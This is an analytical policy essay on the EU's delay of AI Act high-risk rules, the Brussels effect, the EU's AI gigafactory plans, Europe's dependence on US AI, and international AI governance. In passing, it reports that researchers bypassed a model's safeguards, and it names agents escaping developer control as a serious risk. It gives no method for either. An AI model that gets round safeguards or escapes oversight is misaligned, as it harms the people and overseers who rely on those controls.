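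Political demand for a delay also came from within Europe. In September 2024, two months before Trump won re-election, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. In it he blamed heavy and overlapping digital rules for holding back the continent's technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the GPAI duties. A year after his report, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules specifically.

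The Commission turned the companies down within days. Regnier told reporters, "There is no pause," but the Commission proposed one four months later. In those months, the standards bodies missed their second deadline and Draghi made his appeal, but the EU also signed the Turnberry deal and Trump threatened a Section 301 case. The timing therefore fits either explanation of why the Commission changed its mind.

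### Testing the American explanation

The content of the omnibus is better evidence than its timing, and it suggests that the EU was not trying to placate Washington. The obvious concession would have been relief for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers of large models. But the EU did not postpone the AI Office's power to fine them, which was due to begin in August 2026. It also put more of their products under the Office's supervision and introduced a ban that requires image generators to have safeguards. The Commission had proposed giving developers of existing generative systems six extra months to mark their output, and lawmakers cut that to four.

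The delayed rules burden many European companies, such as banks that score borrowers, manufacturers of medical devices, and employers that screen applicants with software. The exemption for machinery helps an industry in which Europe is strong. The dispute that held up the deal in April was over products, as one would expect if European manufacturers were doing much of the lobbying.

Late standards also explain why the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose AI. When the Commission proposed the omnibus, developers of general-purpose AI already had a Code of Practice to follow, and the AI Office had been set up to supervise them. Makers of high-risk systems had no standards to follow, and most countries had not notified a contact point.

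This evidence is weaker than it looks. American companies also sell recruitment software and medical devices in Europe, so they benefited somewhat from the delay. The GPAI duties already applied by November 2025, when the EU was being closely watched for signs that it was giving in to American pressure. A government that wanted to make a concession to Washington without being seen to do so might well have chosen the high-risk rules, where it had a respectable technical excuse.

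There is also some direct evidence of American involvement. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. "Engaging" could mean anything from listening to American views to following American instructions, but the quote makes it hard to argue that the Commission designed the omnibus without considering the US position.

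The EU would probably have delayed the high-risk rules even under a friendly American president, though perhaps later or for less time. Trump announced his investigation almost a month after the Council's final vote, so it couldn't have caused the delay. The lawmakers' letter also came too late, and it didn't stop the Google fine two days later.

If some in Brussels did hope that a lighter AI Act would placate Washington, they have been disappointed. The EU had also cut back its laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains, under pressure from businesses. *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that Washington complained in August 2026 that these cuts didn't go far enough.

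### Retreat or breathing space?

Rights groups objected before the Commission had published its proposal. In November 2025 more than 120 organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, called the planned changes the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Their criticism also covered a companion proposal on data protection, so not all of it applies to the AI omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities were milder in their joint opinion of January 2026, supporting simplification but worrying about postponing core protections while AI was changing so fast.

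The critics have a point about the delay. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm in early 2027 can still sue under discrimination or data protection law. But the software's maker won't yet have to meet the conditions for high-risk systems, and without the documentation those conditions require, the applicant may struggle to prove their case.

An exemption for systems already on sale makes this worse. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A CV-sorting product that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt into the 2030s. The original Act already had a grace period for older systems, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to qualify. Software developers usually update their products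 often, so many will lose the exemption sooner or later, though some may put off improvements to keep it.

Others think the EU loosened its rules too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the omnibus did not fix this. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mostly gave the EU more time. The central requirements for listed uses are indeed unchanged and only start later. But "cosmetic" understates the change for manufacturers. Makers of industrial robots no longer have to apply the Act's high-risk requirements directly, and the narrower definition of a safety component permanently removes some other products from the high-risk category.

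The Commission argues that simplification doesn't reduce protection, and that rules protect nobody if companies can't follow them and authorities can't enforce them. It has also maintained throughout the trade dispute that Europe's digital laws are not up for negotiation. The point about unenforceable rules is a good argument for some delay, but a less convincing one for fixed dates, because the Commission's own first proposal would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready earlier. The claim that simplification doesn't reduce protection also can't be literally true for people whom these systems assess before December 2027.

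Whether the extra time was worth it depends on what the EU does with it. The dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies would face the same problem unless the EU changed the law a second time. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for listed uses begin, to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them.

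## Can the EU sustain AI governance without the United States?

Few developers of the most capable AI models are based in the EU, so its power over them comes mainly from its market. About 450 million people live there, and any company that wants to sell to them has to follow EU rules. Companies sometimes apply those rules worldwide, because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her definition, "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets".

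Governments can also copy EU laws, as many did with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call this a de jure effect. A de facto effect is when companies change the products they sell outside the EU. They tentatively expected the AI Act to have both effects to some degree. But they studied the Commission's first draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so their forecast is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google will do with such models.

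### Can a developer avoid the rules?

Bradford expects the Brussels effect only when five conditions are met. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make strict ones. Whatever it regulates must be unable to move elsewhere, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for Europe.

The EU has a large enough market to sustain AI governance without the United States, and it showed some political will by keeping its duties for general-purpose models when it delayed the high-risk rules. Its capacity is more doubtful because the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people.

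A company like OpenAI wouldn't escape EU rules by moving away as long as it sold to Europeans. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model itself, including from Hugging Face. The AI Act covers such models, but the EU can do little to enforce it against a developer with no business in Europe.

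Companies can often easily make a separate version of a product for Europe. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI restored it within a month, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with the versions of its Llama models that process images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

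GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on late and missing releases, covering 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of releases reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The share was highest for Meta, at about 26% in the EU. Europeans had to wait for the top-ranked model of the day only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached its EU web app 71 days late, although European software developers could build on it immediately.

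GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should weigh such delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). His advice is reasonable, but delays have become rarer, and the companies studied didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026. The data end before the AI Office could fine anyone, so they can't show how developers will react to enforcement.

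A developer can easily change an app for one country, but not the model underneath it. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers are unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If a company tests its model for help with biological weapons because the EU requires it, and then retrains the model to refuse, customers in Brazil get the safer model too. Better security against theft of the model also protects people everywhere. By contrast, a company can choose to send incident reports to Brussels alone, and it can switch off a filter outside the model for customers elsewhere.

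So the Brussels effect should be strongest for testing and security, which matter most for severe risks, but it is hard to show that this has happened. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published safety frameworks before the Code of Practice, and many developers promised to do so at the Seoul summit in 2024. Some of what looks like European influence may be companies doing what they had already planned.

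### Have other governments copied the AI Act?

Few countries have closely copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru as an imitator, though analysts doubt that Peru has the oversight to make its laws work. The paper found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill died in January 2025, when parliament was suspended before an election. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also predicts that the EU's influence will be limited.

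But a country can regulate AI without copying Brussels, and several have.

| Where | Main dates | What it does | Debt to EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Signed September 2025; took effect January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Resembles the Code of Practice, but no direct copy |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Signed December 2025; start date set for January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Mostly follows California |
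| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Passed December 2024; took effect January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" AI, labels on AI content, safety duties for very large models | Substantial: risk categories and a local representative for foreign firms |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature September 2024 | Treaty on AI, human rights and democracy | The EU helped negotiate it while finishing the AI Act |
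| China | Generative AI rules from August 2023; labelling rules from September 2025 | Controls on public AI services; separately, a proposed world AI cooperation body | Little; its generative AI rules came before the AI Act |
| United Nations | Global dialogue from September 2025; scientific panel appointed February 2026 | Discussion and evidence, no binding rules | None |

South Korea borrowed the most from the EU, but the maximum fine under its AI law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own AI convention. The United States signed it under President Biden, but the treaty binds only countries that ratify it.

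California matters more for frontier models because many of their developers are based there. Its law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which for those companies is far less than the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. Still, a company that already has to publish a safety framework in California has less reason to resist writing one for the EU.

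The Trump administration has opposed these state laws as well. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. But the administration also wants some oversight, and its June 2026 executive order asks American companies to give the government 30 days of early access to their latest models, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The EU is therefore less isolated on testing models before release than on binding international rules.

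### Building computing power in Europe

The EU also wants to depend less on American technology. The EU was to provide €50 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion, and companies and investors had pledged the rest. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the EU's first funding would come from existing programmes, such as the research programme Horizon Europe, rather than new money. The plan included a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

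By the time the EU invited bids on 30 July 2026, the plan had changed. It now wants up to seven gigafactories, with about €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Quartz (2026) reported how much EU money each site could get. Up to four smaller projects can receive €100 million each at first and another €400 million later. Up to three larger ones can receive €200 million and then €800 million. For all seven sites, that comes to:

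First phase: (4 × €100 million) + (3 × €200 million) = €1 billion

Second phase: (4 × €400 million) + (3 × €800 million) = €4 billion

Member states must at least match these amounts, which brings the public total to €10 billion. But only the first €1 billion of EU money is committed. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed on, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains.

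The EU and member states won't pay for construction. They promise to buy computing time once a site is running, and the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Private investors must therefore finance a site costing at least €4–5 billion upfront, with the public sector as their only assured customer.

The number of chips is also less certain than it was. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 chips per site. But EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs its shared supercomputers, asks for three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories have (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Sites only have to reach that level in the second phase, according to Quartz, and can at first match the most powerful existing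 facility.

Before the formal call for AI gigafactories, 76 groups said they might bid. Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint bid in November for a gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

All bids were originally due on 12 November. Bidding for the larger sites closed on 3 December, but EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the smaller ones to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It had announced no winners by early December. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it expected to choose them in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so even the first ones probably won't open before the second half of 2028.

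### Regulating companies you depend on

The gigafactories would reduce but not end Europe's dependence on American computing power. The Commission has signed letters of intent for chips with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. Large foreign cloud companies can be anchor customers, so a gigafactory in Europe could rent much of its capacity to Microsoft or Amazon. Open Future found that the services such companies run there may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions.

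A US government order in June 2026 showed how much this matters. Anthropic had just agreed to give the cybersecurity agency ENISA access to Mythos 5, and had publicly released a less powerful model, Fable 5. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off foreigners from both models, after researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards that might have helped attackers. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic restored Mythos to a small group of approved organisations on 30 June and brought back Fable the next day.

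Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, objected that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The French AI and Digital Council called the episode the arrival of the "kill switch" and warned that hosting American services in French data centres wouldn't remove the risk. GovAI suggested that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

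This dependence weakens some regulatory powers more than others. The AI Office can fine a company without using any of its technology. Taking a model off the market is much harder if hospitals and banks rely on it and have no good substitute. An American order could also prevent testing by stopping a developer from giving EU officials access to a model, even if the AI Act requires it. That hasn't happened in an AI Act investigation, but the ENISA case came close.

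The United States also depends on Europe to some extent. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German Marshall Fund notes that no credible export control system for frontier AI will work without allies like the Netherlands. But blocking exports of those machines would also hurt Europe, so the EU would find it hard to threaten this in a dispute over a fine on OpenAI.

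### Is access to the market enough?

After the June cut-off, the Commission maintained that Europe could manage many of these risks on its own terms, with help from existing EU laws on cybersecurity and AI. According to Uuk, the campaigners and researchers who called for full enforcement in November added that it would benefit European companies. The best evidence for this position is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice after Washington had attacked the draft, and none has left Europe to avoid it.

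Some members of the European Parliament are less confident. In September 2026 von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Sceptics replied that most leading developers are based outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). The AI Act applies to foreign companies, so this is a weak objection to it. It is a strong objection to pacing, because the EU can keep a finished model out of Europe but can't stop a company from training one elsewhere.

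A more modest view is that the EU can enforce its rules at home but won't lead the world. CEPA's short list of imitators supports this view. Under Bradford's theory, however, companies can spread European practices even if no other parliament copies the law. Both could be right, because European rules may make a model safer everywhere if its developer sells in Europe but have no effect on a model whose developer doesn't.

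Others don't want the EU to lead. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the export of EU rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that laws modelled on the GDPR have seriously hindered innovation in poorer countries. The argument gives those countries a reason to be careful about copying the AI Act, but it applies less to the Act's rules for frontier models, which fall mostly on a few very large companies.

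### Should Europe build first?

Another worry is that the EU will bargain its rules away because it has too little AI industry of its own. A foreign government that can cut off an AI service could use that threat to seek softer rules. The French AI and Digital Council doesn't go quite that far, but it calls dependence on American or Chinese models "a first-order vulnerability" and wants Europe to develop frontier models as well as applications.

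So far the EU has been willing to penalize US technology companies despite pressure from Washington. It fined Google in July, three weeks after Fable came back and during a tariff dispute. But Washington wasn't threatening to cut off access to Google Search, so a large AI Act fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a better test of that willingness.

A stronger domestic industry might not protect the rules. It would give the EU alternatives to American models, but European companies would also lobby against rules that cost them money, as Mistral did when it joined the 2025 call for a pause. Politicians may find these companies harder to refuse than foreign ones.

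Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI and a former co-head of the software company SAP, wants Europe to move faster on industrial AI. On 30 November he presented a plan calling for simpler rules, quicker certification and more investment, and said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)). In the plan, he urges Europe to lead in the industries where AI has the most potential (EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026)).

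Simpler certification could well help a factory or a medical device maker, but it is less clear that lighter duties for frontier developers would help Europe build. The gigafactories are waiting for national budgets, not for permission under the AI Act, and would probably open after Snabe's window has closed. If lawmakers want Europeans to get new models sooner, GovAI's findings suggest looking first at how authorities apply data protection law.

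### Who else would have to agree?

The most serious risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or agents that escape their developers' control, could reach Europe from a model that nobody sells there. This is the best argument for an international agreement, but supporters of such an agreement disagree about who should join.

The German Marshall Fund considers full technological independence for Europe neither achievable nor practical. It proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI that could settle disputes over export controls before they escalate. At the G7 summit in France in June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition to set binding safety rules, with controls on chip sales to adversaries. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to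 support it.

The United States has refused binding international rules, so Europe could wait years for it to agree to any. The EU sees an opportunity after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact and is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress would take time. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president still conducts American diplomacy.

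A coalition of allies would also leave out China. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, so a Western agreement alone would not cover some very capable models. The US and China already plan to set up their own channel for handling AI incidents, and the EU isn't part of that plan.
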